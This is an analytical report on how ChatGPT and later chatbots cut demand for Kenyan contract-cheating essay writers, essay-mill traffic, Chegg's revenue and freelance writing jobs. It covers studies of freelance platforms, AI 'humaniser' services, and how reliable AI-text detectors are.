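(p for the chatbot − p for the bought essay) × D = (2% − 1%) × $2,000 = $20

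This is $4 a page, which the site, the account owner and the writer would have to share. Before ChatGPT, a Kenyan writer's share alone might have been $6 a page. At $4, the trade makes no sense for anyone unless the writer also uses a chatbot.

For ordinary coursework, chatbots have probably closed the gap in quality with paid essays, which was much wider in 2022. Carrigan thinks that only the generation of models that included GPT-5.2 could be expected to produce a good essay from a title alone, but also asks how many of the essay mills' products were good to begin with. In November 2026 England's university regulator, the Office for Students, urged universities to make their assessments more reliable, out of concern that AI can produce high-scoring work whether or not the student has the skills, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable*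 (2026).

The example also shows why the number of students using AI is a poor measure of lost orders. Suppose a second student values the grade and the time half as much. A bought essay would leave this student $70 worse off, so they never bought one. The chatbot, at a 2% chance of detection, leaves them $15 better off, so they start cheating, but writers in Nairobi lose no income as a result.

Many students who use AI for coursework may never have paid for an essay. *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (Goodman, 2026) cites a British survey in which the share of students using AI to help with assessments rose from 53% in late 2023 to 94% in late 2025. Much of that use is permitted, such as asking for an explanation of a difficult reading. In Australia, about 8% of students had ever paid for an assignment. If the British share was similar, most of these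 AI users never bought an essay.

### Who leaves first, and who might still pay

Under this model, essay sites would first lose students who wanted a short, routine essay and would be happy with a pass. For these students, price was a large part of the downside of buying an essay, and chatbots could write a good enough one early on. Most jobs that reached Kenyan writers were due within a day or two, which suggests that short assignments made up much of their work.

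Students who paid because they struggled with English should also have stopped buying essays early. They were among the most likely buyers. In Curtis's survey, they were three times as likely as native speakers to admit to this kind of cheating. Chatbots are best at writing fluent English, and a student can write a rough draft in their own words and have the chatbot correct it.

That kind of use probably feels less like cheating. Rigby and colleagues cite research suggesting that many people are dishonest only as far as they can still think well of themselves, and that some people see buying an essay as more blatant than copying and pasting. Paying a stranger is a single, obvious step, whereas a student using a chatbot can ask for an outline first, then a better opening paragraph, then the rest. The table gives both options the same moral cost, so it probably makes buying an essay look more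 attractive than many students would find it.

Some buyers had stronger reasons to keep paying:

- **Long theses.** A thesis may need original data, a consistent argument over many chapters and months of changes for a supervisor. The stakes are also higher, so students will pay more. British prices reach £20,000 for postgraduate work, according to *Widespread cheating on university essays is an ‘open secret’*. Chatbots that can search for and read sources have weakened this protection.
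- **Live exams.** When an invigilator watches the room or the screen, the student may need another person to take their place. In the Twitter study, this cost far more than coursework did.
- **Whole courses.** Someone who pays for a whole online course is also paying never to log in, take a quiz or reply on a discussion board. A chatbot that writes answers on request leaves the student to do all of that.
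- **Fear of AI detectors.** Many universities use software that claims to recognise AI text. Whatever its accuracy, a student who believes the risk is 10% will behave as in the last column of the table. The British students' strong reaction to a 1-in-1,000 risk suggests that even a poor detector could frighten some of them into paying a person.

Fear of detectors is an unreliable basis for an essay-writing business, because buyers can't tell who wrote the essay or whether a chatbot did. Carrigan notes the irony that a student might pay for an essay that the writer produced with a chatbot the student could have used. This is the old lemons problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, except that the student could now have had the bad product for free.

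British universities are also relying more on declarations, admissions and vivas to identify cheating, according to Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of misconduct procedures at all 140 of them. In a viva, students answer questions about their work in person. This is as risky for a student who bought an essay as for one who used a chatbot, and perhaps more so, because the chatbot user at least had to read the drafts. If vivas become common, hiring a human writer will give students less protection from being caught.

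## What happened to essay writers and essay sites after 2022?

Kenyan essay writers lost orders in early 2023, regained some within months, and then lost most of their business over the next three years. This account rests mainly on interviews with a few writers. Visits to essay websites and revenue at Chegg, an American homework-help company, also fell, but neither measures Kenyan writers' earnings.

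### A dip, a recovery and a long decline

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, a reporter for Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, interviewed Kenyan essay writers. Langat, a maths graduate in Kericho who wrote mostly about nursing and healthcare, said income had "dropped significantly" at the start of the year, when everyone rushed to try the new tools. By May the market had picked up again. Langat thought this was because some lecturers had learned to tell AI text from original work.

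Harold, a student in Wisconsin, was one of the customers who came back. He had spent $1,100 on four essays over two years, or $275 each. He tried ChatGPT, had the work returned to him once, and went back to "academic writers in Africa". In terms of the earlier model, that experience raised his estimate of the chance of detection enough to outweigh the savings from a free essay. Laura, a 22-year-old statistics student in Nairobi with three accounts and a team of writers, told the same reporter that she made $3,000 to $7,000 in a good month.

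The early dip may not have been large. Melia and colleagues surveyed online writers in February 2023, around the time Langat was describing, and found monthly incomes close to those of 2018. The writers may have reported their usual income rather than that month's, and some wrote web articles instead of essays, but a sudden collapse that winter would probably have shown up in the survey.

Conditions seem to have worsened in 2024. People Daily's *Kenya’s academic writers scramble as AI takes jobs* is undated but appears to be from 2025. In it, Benjamin Ngugi, a Nairobi writer with more than six years in the trade, said that jobs had been very hard to get "since last year" for anyone without long-standing clients. Miriam, a psychology graduate, described refreshing her email all day, hoping for an order. The percentages the article cites from a Harvard Business School report describe freelance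 platforms, not essay sites.

In September 2026, Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that Kenya's essay-writing industry had shrunk to almost nothing. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022* retells their story, including the career of Teresios Bundi. Bundi moved to Nairobi in 2011 and took up essay writing at a friend's suggestion. He estimates that he wrote more than 2,500 essays over twelve years. He charged $40 to $70 a paper and rented a house near a university, which he filled with desks and mattresses for the students he hired. He now works for a German government development organisation.

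A free chatbot took more than three years to do this much damage, partly because early versions wrote essays like the one Harold got back. That problem has largely gone away. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that AI could answer almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum.

Repeat customers probably slowed the decline too. Students who already trusted a Kenyan writer in 2022 had some reason to stay with that writer until graduation, while those who started university in 2024 had a chatbot and had never needed a writer. If this is right, writers first stopped gaining new clients, then lost their existing ones as those students graduated. That would explain why Ngugi found work scarce except for people with established clients.

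### How much income disappeared

Nobody has payroll or tax data over time for this trade, and many writers worked under another person's account, often under a false name. Even the peak number of writers is doubtful. The New York Times story puts it at 40,000 or more in Nairobi, but that figure probably began as a count of all Kenyan online workers.

A survey-based estimate puts the number of writers at 15,000 to 25,000. At a typical $250 a month each, they earned $45 million to $75 million a year from essays. If the industry really has shrunk to almost nothing, nearly all of that income is gone. These figures exclude the larger earnings of account holders. They also leave out whatever the writers went on to earn elsewhere, so they don't show how much poorer the writers became overall.

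Most descriptions of the good years are recollections, often by people who did unusually well. Bundi remembers making at least five times what a job in public health would have paid, but he owned a business. The students who slept on his mattresses presumably made much less, and they are the people researchers most need to find. But a reporter looking for essay writers in 2026 will mostly meet those who are still writing, or former writers like Bundi who are willing to give their names.

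KQED's *Before ChatGPT, There Were 'Shadow Scholars'*, an undated podcast page, does not describe a collapse and refers in the present tense to thousands of Kenyans who make their living writing student essays. But the podcast is about a documentary that had not yet come out, and the description may reflect the years when the director was filming. The New York Times account deserves more weight because it is more recent and came from reporters in Nairobi, although its phrase "almost nothing" is a journalist's summary, not a count.

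### What visits to essay sites show

Web traffic gives a more continuous record than interviews. Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues tracked 44 Spanish sites in *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*. Visits from unpaid search results surged during the pandemic, probably because universities set more assessments remotely, then declined from 2023 as AI tools spread.

*Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), a related conference abstract from the University of the Balearic Islands, covers 63 sites and reports a significant rise in organic traffic, particularly between 2021 and 2023. The two results are compatible if visits peaked around the time ChatGPT arrived.

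Some of those visitors would have left anyway once exams moved back to campus. The timing favours AI as the main cause, since the fall came in 2023, well after most universities had reopened. But these sites sell to Spanish students, and few Kenyans are likely to have written for them, so the study is better evidence of how students behaved than of what happened to orders in Nairobi.

English-language sites are closer to the Kenyan trade. Joseph Thibault, who runs a company called Cursive, keeps a database of these sites. Carrigan reports that, in Thibault's data, visits to essay mills have dropped significantly but not disappeared. Visits to services that openly offer students AI writing help have jumped. Carrigan suspects that parts of the industry have switched to selling AI-assisted cheating.

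Thibault has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Cursive's *Contract Cheating*, a collection of the company's posts, he made the list partly so that universities could block the sites, and the company sells software that checks whether students wrote their own work. Evidence that cheating has moved to new services helps sell such software. That doesn't make the data wrong, and the reported fall in visits to the old essay mills doesn't help his sales.

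Traffic data have other problems:

- **They are estimates.** Outside researchers can't see a site's own visitor logs, so they use commercial tools such as Semrush. Font-Julian (2026), in *Métricas SEO y Visibilidad académica en la web*, compared Semrush with a rival, Ahrefs. The two tools differed most in the web pages they listed, so a study of the most visible pages depends on which tool the researcher picks.
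- **Sites come and go.** An essay mill that reopens under a new address drops out of a fixed list, and its visits seem to vanish.
- **Search engines changed.** Google now answers many questions itself. The UCLA Anderson Review cites an Ahrefs finding that about 46% of searches of seven or more words brought up an AI summary, against 9.5% of single-word searches. A student who pastes in an essay question may never reach another website. News sites suffered as well. After August 2024 their traffic fell by about 13% relative to retail sites, according to a study described in PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired*.

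Even a perfect count of visits would not reveal what writers earned. The link between the two is:

Writers' income = visits × share of visits that lead to an order × price × writers' share of the price

The same drop in an essay site's traffic can accompany very different losses for its writers. Suppose a hypothetical site gets 100,000 visits a month, 1% of visits lead to a $100 order, and writers receive 20% of the price. They earn $20,000 in total. If visits then fall by half, but most of the students who leave were only browsing, the share of visits that lead to an order might rise to 1.5%. The site would get 750 orders and writers would earn $15,000, a loss of 25%. If the site also used AI to write half of those orders, writers would earn only $7,500, a loss of 63%.

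Both changes are plausible. Comas Forgas and colleagues found that visitors who came through paid advertisements engaged more with the sites, which suggests that organic traffic doesn't always include the most serious buyers. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* identifies illegal advertisements for AI-enhanced essay mills, and VICTVS's *Tackling Academic Dishonesty* (2025) describes companies that have built their entire service around AI and present it as a more student-focused alternative to ChatGPT. A student who pays one of these companies adds to an essay site's traffic and revenue without sending any money to Kenya. Traffic also misses students who order from a trusted writer over WhatsApp without visiting a site.

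### Chegg's accounts

Chegg offers a rare view of actual spending because, as a listed company, it must publish its revenue. Its main academic product, Chegg Study, is a subscription service that gives students help at any hour. Chegg isn't an essay mill, but Plagiarism Today's August 2023 article *What is Next for Essay Mills?* describes it as widely considered the most popular cheating website. In May 2023 Chegg disclosed that ChatGPT was hurting its business, and its shares lost nearly half their value.

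The revenue figures below come from Chegg (2025), Chegg (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Chegg's Academic Services business sells study help, and the rest of the company, Chegg Skilling, sells job-related and language courses.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Change from a year earlier | Academic Services revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | About $136 million (calculated from the later fall) | – | – |
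| July–September 2025 | $77.7 million | −43% | $60.2 million |
| April–June 2026 | $51.8 million | −51% | About $34.3 million (total minus Skilling) |
| July–September 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% | $30.0 million |

Chegg's total revenue fell by about two thirds in two years, and its Academic Services revenue halved in one year. The company blamed lower site traffic, fewer subscribers and the wider use of free and paid AI services. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said AI had "hit our business hard". This explanation is believable because a chatbot does much of what Chegg's subscribers were paying for, although a chief executive may prefer to blame a new technology rather than his own decisions.

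The timing of Chegg's decline is similar to the Kenyan writers' account. Almost two years after ChatGPT's release, Chegg still brought in about $136 million a quarter, and the steepest losses came later. Chegg also reported very strong monthly retention among existing Chegg Study subscribers. If so, much of the damage came from students who never signed up, just as Ngugi's trade still had its old clients but few new ones.

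PPC Land's *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY* reports an outside firm's estimate that Chegg's web visits fell by 61% in a year. Chegg's academic revenue fell by less in the year to September 2026, although the two periods may not match exactly. Estimating the company's income from its traffic would therefore have somewhat overstated the loss.

### Making AI text look human

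According to The Next Web, most of the essay work left in Kenya is editing AI-written papers so that detection software doesn't flag them. People in the trade call this humanising. A humaniser can be a person or a program. *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*, Ground News' summary of reporting by NBC News, reports that 43 of these programs received 33.9 million visits in a single month.

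Alphline, a Kenyan writer who gave The New York Times only her first name, says business is as good as ever. She drafts with AI and prefers to rewrite the text by hand rather than use automatic tools. She thinks the students who get caught are those with no writing experience. Kevin, a long-time writer who spoke to People Daily, also drafts with AI and sells "premium editing", but finds the income inconsistent because "everyone is trying to do the same".

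Both accounts could be accurate. AI lets a writer finish an essay much faster, so a few writers can now handle orders that once required many. Alphline could have as much work as before while most of her former competitors have none.

In 2023, Plagiarism Today predicted that essay mills would shrink and their writers would turn to AI, and both seem to have happened. It also predicted that the surviving mills would specialise in theses and other long projects and charge more, because they couldn't compete with free chatbots on price. There is less sign of that in Kenya. Humanising AI text is closer to the opposite, because the student or the writer's own chatbot has already done most of the work, and customers who find the price too high can use a program instead.

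Those programs compete directly with Kenyan writers and have much larger advertising budgets. Videos on TikTok and YouTube promote them to students, according to the Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). The videos also promote autotypers, which imitate a person typing, including pauses and corrected mistakes, in case a lecturer checks how the student produced the document. A person can still offer more careful work. Turnitin's *Bringing transparency to the writing process* describes paid rewriting services that match the text to a student's academic ability and command of the language. Turnitin sells detection software, so it has a reason to make the threat sound serious.

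### How reliable the detectors are

An AI detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage from patterns in its wording. It can miss AI text or flag text a person wrote, and humanisers depend on both kinds of error.

Rewriting makes detectors much worse at catching AI text. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper on detecting humanised writing, reports that Google researchers showed in 2023 that a paraphrasing model could reword AI text without changing its meaning and escape most detection. A wave of commercial humanisers followed. The University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth (2025), cites work on the faults of detection by two of its economists, Alex Imas and Brian Jabarian, and says that students using humanisers reduced detection rates by 40% or more.

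A 40% reduction in detection may not be enough for a nervous student. If a detector normally caught 90 of every 100 AI essays, it would still catch 54. The imaginary student in the earlier example went back to the essay site once the chance of detection rose above 4%. This leaves some work for writers like Alphline, if rewriting by hand works better than the software. So far, the evidence that it does comes mostly from the writers themselves.

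Some of the 33.9 million visits to humaniser sites come from people who have not cheated but worry about being falsely accused. The Next Web reports that one detector wrongly flagged a Berkeley professor's own opinion article as AI-written. Ground News mentions lawsuits by students who say software wrongly accused them, and says non-native English speakers are especially affected. Some students now run their own honest work through a detector and revise it before handing it in.

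The same error could hurt Kenyan writers who don't use AI. Harold paid them because a professor was less likely to object to their essays than to ChatGPT's. If detectors flag non-native speakers' writing more often, they will also flag some essays written in Nairobi without AI. Human judgement is no more reliable. An IT lecturer at a Kenyan university told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that he recognised AI essays by their lack of spelling and grammar mistakes. By that test, a good writer's own work would look AI-generated, and a student could disguise an AI essay by adding a few typos.

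Writers can earn money from humanising only while detectors are accurate enough to worry students but can still be fooled. If universities stopped trusting the software, students could hand in a chatbot's essay unchanged. If the software became very accurate, rewriting would no longer help, and students who still wanted to cheat would have to pay a person to write the essay from scratch. That outcome would suit Kenyan writers best, but the industry doesn't seem to expect it. In 2026 the parent company of Grammarly, a writing assistant, bought the detection firm GPTZero. Tech Brew's *Typo your way out of trouble* notes that the parent company's head of education had called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

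## How far did demand for freelance writing fall, and was ChatGPT the cause?

In the eight to ten months after ChatGPT's release, clients on large freelance platforms posted roughly a fifth to a third fewer writing jobs than they would probably have posted without it. ChatGPT was very likely the main cause. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on Kenyan essay writers because platforms record every job posting and every contract. Yet published estimates of the loss range from 2% to more than 50%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

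The three main studies all use difference-in-differences, but with different comparison groups.

### Following individual freelancers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed 79,322 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. Only 16% lived in the United States. The researchers downloaded public profiles, which include each person's work history on the site, and kept only freelancers who offered one type of service. The affected group sold writing, editing and proofreading. The comparison group worked in other occupations, excluding design and illustration, which image generators had already begun to affect.

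After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. Their chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points. Those who did find work started 4.7% fewer jobs. The losses were still growing when the data ended, as the same researchers pointed out in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*

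Most people in the sample had little work to lose. In an average month only 18% started a job, and average earnings on the platform were $181. The sample also leaves out some of the people who lost most, because the researchers collected the profiles in April 2023 and missed any writer who had already run out of work and closed their account.

The result for earnings is less certain than that for jobs. The main estimate adjusts for each freelancer's ratings, past income and past jobs. Without those adjustments, the fall in earnings shrinks to 3.5% and is not statistically significant, while the fall in jobs is 1.5% and remains significant.

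### Counting job posts

Xinrong Zhu, an economist at Imperial College London, writes that reports of Kenyan essay writers losing work in early 2023 made her team wonder who else was affected. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large platform they do not name. They kept only fixed-price jobs of the types they wanted to compare, which left about 1.2 million posts from 540,000 clients.

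The researchers grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for. "Automation-prone" jobs were writing, engineering, and software, app and web development. "Manual-intensive" jobs were data entry, audio services and video services. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, automation-prone posts fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive ones. Writing posts fell the most, by 30%.

Readers can reproduce the 30% from the paper's summary figures, each of which is an average across countries and weeks. The figures use logarithms because equal differences between logarithms correspond to equal percentage changes.

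| Job type | Log of posts before ChatGPT | Log of posts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Audio services | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Video services | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |

The logarithm of the number of job posts fell by 0.49 for writing and by an average of 0.13 for the three comparison job types, a difference of 0.36. Since e^−0.36 ≈ 0.70, there were about 30% fewer writing posts than there would have been if writing had fallen only as much as the comparison types.

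The table also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Demand for writing fell by about 39% in a simple before-and-after comparison, by about 34% relative to video alone, and by about 22% relative to data entry alone. Data entry is an odd choice for work that AI should not affect, since much of it consists of moving text from one place to another. If ChatGPT reduced demand for data entry too, the 30% estimate is too low.

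The choice of statistical method matters less. When Demirci and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other methods, the estimated fall in demand for writing ranged from 21% to 32%. The published 30% is near the top of that range. They left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had been affecting it for years.

### Sorting posts into 116 skills

"Writing" covers very different jobs, from a 100-word product description to a novel. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) divided more than three million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 skill clusters. The posts are from another unnamed platform dataset, which comes from the same project as the Online Labour Index.

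The researchers then gave each cluster one of three labels, using their own judgement and OpenAI's model GPT-4o:

- **Substitutable** (12 clusters): someone without expertise could use a language model to do the task about as well as a freelancer.
- **Complementary** (59 clusters): the task still needs an expert, but a language model could at least halve the time it takes.
- **Unaffected** (45 clusters): a language model gives only limited help.

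They based the labels on what language models could do in November 2022. But they assigned the labels in 2024, when they could already have known which kinds of work had declined, and this may have influenced their decisions on borderline cases.

Posts in the substitutable clusters, nearly all of them for writing or translation, fell by 24% relative to the unaffected ones. Complementary work showed no clear change overall, although some kinds grew quickly. Most of the substitutable clusters that clearly declined fell by 20% to 50%. Blog writing, the largest cluster, fell by 20%, while text for property listings fell by 52% and "About us" pages by 59%. The researchers warn against relying on the figure for any single cluster, because some were already rising or falling before ChatGPT, and among so many estimates a few will be extreme by chance.

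The loss was concentrated in short jobs. Posts for substitutable work lasting up to three weeks fell by about 25%. For longer jobs, the estimated falls were between 6% and 13%, too small to distinguish from zero. Substitution should produce this pattern. A shop owner can easily give a chatbot a small, self-contained order, but a freelancer who has written a company's newsletter for a year has knowledge of the company that the chatbot lacks.

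Posts for substitutable work fell by about 11% in absolute terms. They fell by 24% relative to unaffected work, which grew by 17% over the same period, so a cluster that started with 100 posts and would have grown to 117 ended with 117 × 0.76 = 89. Teutloff and colleagues put the absolute fall at 7% because they subtract one percentage from the other, when the two changes should be multiplied. The Online Labour Observatory, which made a simple before-and-after comparison, found a drop of about 10% in writing and translation, close to the 11% figure.

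One finding is mildly reassuring for freelancers in poorer countries. In the study, people in high-wage countries typically did the substitutable work, while people in middle-income countries often did the complementary work. But the substitutable group includes translation between European languages, which few people in Nairobi or Dhaka were selling, so the finding is weak evidence about who was writing cheap blog posts.

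### How one market can produce both 2% and 21%

The large gap between the Upwork result and the other two comes partly from the difference between job posts and contracts. Zhu reasonably argues that posts are the better measure of demand, because whether a freelancer wins work also depends on their skills and on how many others apply. But as few as 25% of the posts in her team's data led to a hire, and repeat contracts need no new post, so contracts should fall less than posts.

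The 2% is also lower than the real fall in contracts because of how Hui and colleagues measured it. They converted each freelancer's monthly job count into a score using the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm but can handle zero. No jobs gives a score of 0, one job gives 0.88, three jobs give 1.82 and four jobs give 2.09. They then read a fall of 0.02 in the average score as a fall of 2%. This works when most of the counts are large, but 82% of the monthly counts in their data were zero and could not fall any further.

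To illustrate both effects, suppose a platform has 1,000 writers. Before ChatGPT, 120 of them get one job a month, 60 get four, and the rest get none. After ChatGPT, 12 of the writers who had one job get none, and 28 of those who had four get three. Demand for manual work stays the same, so there is no change to subtract.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New writing posts | 1,000 | 790 | −21% |
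| Posts that lead to a hire | 250 | 210 | −16% |
| Repeat contracts without a new post | 110 | 110 | 0% |
| **All contracts** | **360** | **320** | **−11%** |
| Writers with any work | 180 | 168 | −7% |
| Average score | 0.231 | 0.213 | −0.018, or "about 2%" |

One research team could report that demand on this platform fell by 21% and another that it fell by 2%, and both could have calculated correctly. The writers have lost 11% of their contracts.

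The Upwork study's own figures imply a loss of about that size. The share of freelancers who found work in a given month fell by 1.2 points from 18%, a drop of about 7%, and those who did find work had 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these falls mean about 11% fewer contracts (0.933 × 0.953 ≈ 0.889). The paper puts the fall in the chance of finding work at about 10%, which would make the total about 14%. These rough estimates are probably closer to what writers experienced than 2% is. The 5.2% fall in earnings has the same problem, so it is better evidence that earnings fell than of how far they fell.

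Three other differences between the studies widen the gap:

- **People can change what they sell.** A count of writing posts records only writing. The Upwork study follows a person, so a copywriter who loses two articles and picks up two data-entry jobs appears to have lost nothing.
- **The comparison groups differ.** Teutloff and colleagues compare writing with work that was growing, and Demirci and colleagues with work that was shrinking. The absolute falls in the two studies, about 11% and 39%, are therefore much further apart than the relative falls of 24% and 30%.
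- **The periods differ.** The Upwork data stop five months after ChatGPT's release. The other two studies cover eight and about ten months, which gave more clients time to try the chatbot.

### Could something else have caused the fall?

The general drop in demand for online work before ChatGPT's release can't explain these results, because it affected the comparison jobs too. A slump in writing alone could, however. Businesses that moved online during lockdowns needed web pages, product descriptions and blog posts, and by 2023 many may have had all the text they wanted.

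The timing counts against this explanation. If writing had been falling back from a pandemic peak, it should have started to decline relative to other work when shops and offices reopened. Demirci and colleagues found that automation-prone and manual-intensive posts rose and fell together from July 2021 until ChatGPT's release, and diverged only afterwards. Teutloff and colleagues found the same pattern. They also ran a placebo test, in which they discarded all data from after the release and pretended that ChatGPT had come out on 30 May 2022. They found no effect, which is what we would expect if writing was not already in decline. Demirci and colleagues also found no effect in a similar test.

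Neither check is conclusive. Demirci and colleagues tested whether the earlier trends differed and got a p-value of 0.18, meaning that if the trends were identical, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time. The test doesn't reject parallel trends, but with so few job types it could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also excluded search-engine optimisation, social media marketing and statistical analysis because demand for these had not moved in parallel with the rest before ChatGPT. They say that including them makes no significant difference. Still, the marketing departments that order search-engine and social media work also order blog posts, so the market for writing may already have been changing before ChatGPT.

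Job posts for writing dropped sharply, while those for video barely fell. Marketing departments buy both, and would probably have cut both if their budgets had shrunk.

Writing also fell behind other work by a similar amount in both sets of job posts, even though every job type in the analysis declined in one set and unaffected work grew by 17% in the other. This would be unlikely if the cause were a local slump or a change in one website's fees. Teutloff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a change in the platform's marketing or prices, although visits to the site stayed about level.

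Hui and colleagues also checked whether the fall was seasonal, since ChatGPT came out just before Christmas. When they compared the writers with themselves in the same months a year earlier, the losses remained and were often larger. They also found almost exactly the same falls in jobs and earnings among designers and illustrators after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. This was several months before ChatGPT and affected different people, so an event specific to writing that winter could not explain both results.

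### What people searched for

To link the lost posts more directly to ChatGPT, Demirci and colleagues measured how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with a type of work, as in "ChatGPT writing". Searches that paired it with data entry, audio or video stayed close to zero, while searches that paired it with writing or coding rose quickly. Job types that attracted more of these searches lost more posts. An increase of one standard deviation in search interest, roughly a typical difference between observations, was associated with 8% fewer posts.

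This pattern supports the view that ChatGPT caused the fall, since a post-pandemic slump would not produce it, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. People search for "ChatGPT writing" because ChatGPT can write, so the searches largely repeat the researchers' original division of jobs into exposed and unexposed. The comparison also rests on only a few job types. And the person searching could be a freelancer who wants to work faster rather than a client who wants to replace one.

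### More applicants for each job

The number of applicants per post rose, whereas it should have fallen if clients had stopped posting because good freelancers had already left the platforms. Demirci and colleagues found 8.6% more bids per post in automation-prone work. Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per substitutable post rose by about 22% relative to unaffected work.

Teutloff and colleagues found that the fall in job posts accounted for nearly all of the increase in applications per job. Chatbots could also have raised this ratio by letting freelancers write more proposals in a day, but the study found no clear change in the total number of applications. If 22% more people apply for each job and the client still hires one of them, the average applicant's chance of winning falls by 18%.

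Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, reached a similar conclusion from records of posts, bids and completed transactions between September 2021 and August 2023. In the work most exposed to AI, demand shrank more than the supply of freelancers did. Many freelancers evidently stayed and kept bidding. Some depended on the platform for a full-time living, and chatbots may have kept the remaining jobs worth competing for by making them quicker to do.

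The evidence on prices is mixed, although more bidders competing for fewer jobs should push prices down. Among clients who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT, maximum budgets for automation-prone work rose by 5.7%. The final version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* describes the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. If clients used a chatbot for the simple, cheap jobs, the average budget would rise even if no freelancer got a better rate for the same work. Teutloff and colleagues estimate a relative fall in budgets of about 12%, but the change is not statistically significant, so budgets may not have fallen at all. These figures also measure what clients offered, and the winning bids may have been lower.

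### Did clients really replace writers with ChatGPT?

ChatGPT could have caused hiring to fall without substituting for writers, because it lets weak writers submit polished proposals. If clients could no longer tell good applicants from bad ones, some may have given up on hiring.

Teutloff and colleagues consider a version of this explanation, in which less qualified people flooded the market, and think it unlikely because the number of applications did not rise, budgets did not clearly change, and clients on the platform can withhold payment for bad work. These points are reasonable but not conclusive, since the same people could have sent the same number of proposals while the proposals became less informative. Losses were concentrated in short jobs, which is better evidence for substitution because those are the jobs a client can most easily do with a chatbot. None of the three studies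 has data on what clients did after deciding not to post a job.

### Did ChatGPT affect the comparison groups too?

All three estimates assume that ChatGPT had little effect on the comparison jobs. This is probably their weakest assumption, and if it is wrong, the estimates could be too high or too low.

Hui and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because ChatGPT may also have hurt the comparison occupations. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers already on the platform moved towards programming after ChatGPT's release, helped by the chatbot's ability to write code. The Upwork study includes programmers in its comparison group, so any contracts those programmers lost to the newcomers would make the writers' loss look smaller.

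The opposite error would be that ChatGPT increased demand for the comparison jobs. This matters most for Teutloff and colleagues, because the 17% growth in those jobs accounts for more than half of their estimated 24% relative fall. They checked one possible source of error by removing every cluster in which graphic design was an important skill, since image generators were changing that market, and the results hardly changed. That doesn't show why the other comparison clusters grew. If ChatGPT caused all of the growth, the loss due to ChatGPT would be only the 11% absolute fall.

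A text generator is unlikely to have caused so much growth across 45 kinds of unrelated work in ten months. Even in that extreme case, writing would have declined, so these errors affect the estimated size of the decline more than the conclusion that there was one.

### What later data add

The three studies end between April and September 2023, when many clients had only just tried ChatGPT and its answers were much worse than those of current models. Later data suggest that demand for writing kept falling. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that content-writing posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of all posts between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, and that writing was still losing share in 2026. The comparison starts after ChatGPT's release, so this decline is in addition to most of the early losses.

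Contracts show a similar trend. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) estimates that contracts in the most exposed category on Upwork were 7% lower relative to an unexposed one over the whole period from ChatGPT's release to March 2026, and 9.6% lower in the final year. The real percentage loss is probably larger, because more than half of the quarterly contract counts in the data are zero and this paper also uses a logarithmic scale.

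Ordinary employment has reacted much less. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider research, compares the 20% to 50% falls in freelance writing and translation with effects of less than 1% in Denmark's labour market. Two people worked on both the review and the study of 116 skill clusters, so the review does not independently confirm those falls. The contrast is still plausible, because an employer has to dismiss a staff writer or wait for one to leave, whereas a client can simply not post the next job.

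Spending records show that businesses that had used freelance sites later spent a smaller share of their money there and a larger share on AI. Ryan Stevens works at Ramp, an American company whose software handles other businesses' payments. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examined businesses that had paid for work through Upwork, Fiverr or similar sites in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The share of their total spending that went to these sites fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that had used freelance sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

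Businesses increased their AI spending by much less than they saved on freelancers. Those that had relied most on freelance sites spent an extra three cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. In the next group the figure was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure lies between the two. These figures leave out other costs, such as the time employees spend writing prompts and correcting the results.

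These records cover all freelance work, including design and code, so they can't show how much writers lost. They probably also exaggerate the effect of AI. Stevens chose businesses that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway, such as a company that paid for a website that spring and didn't need another in 2025. The heaviest users had also spent significantly more in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending may have been falling before ChatGPT existed.

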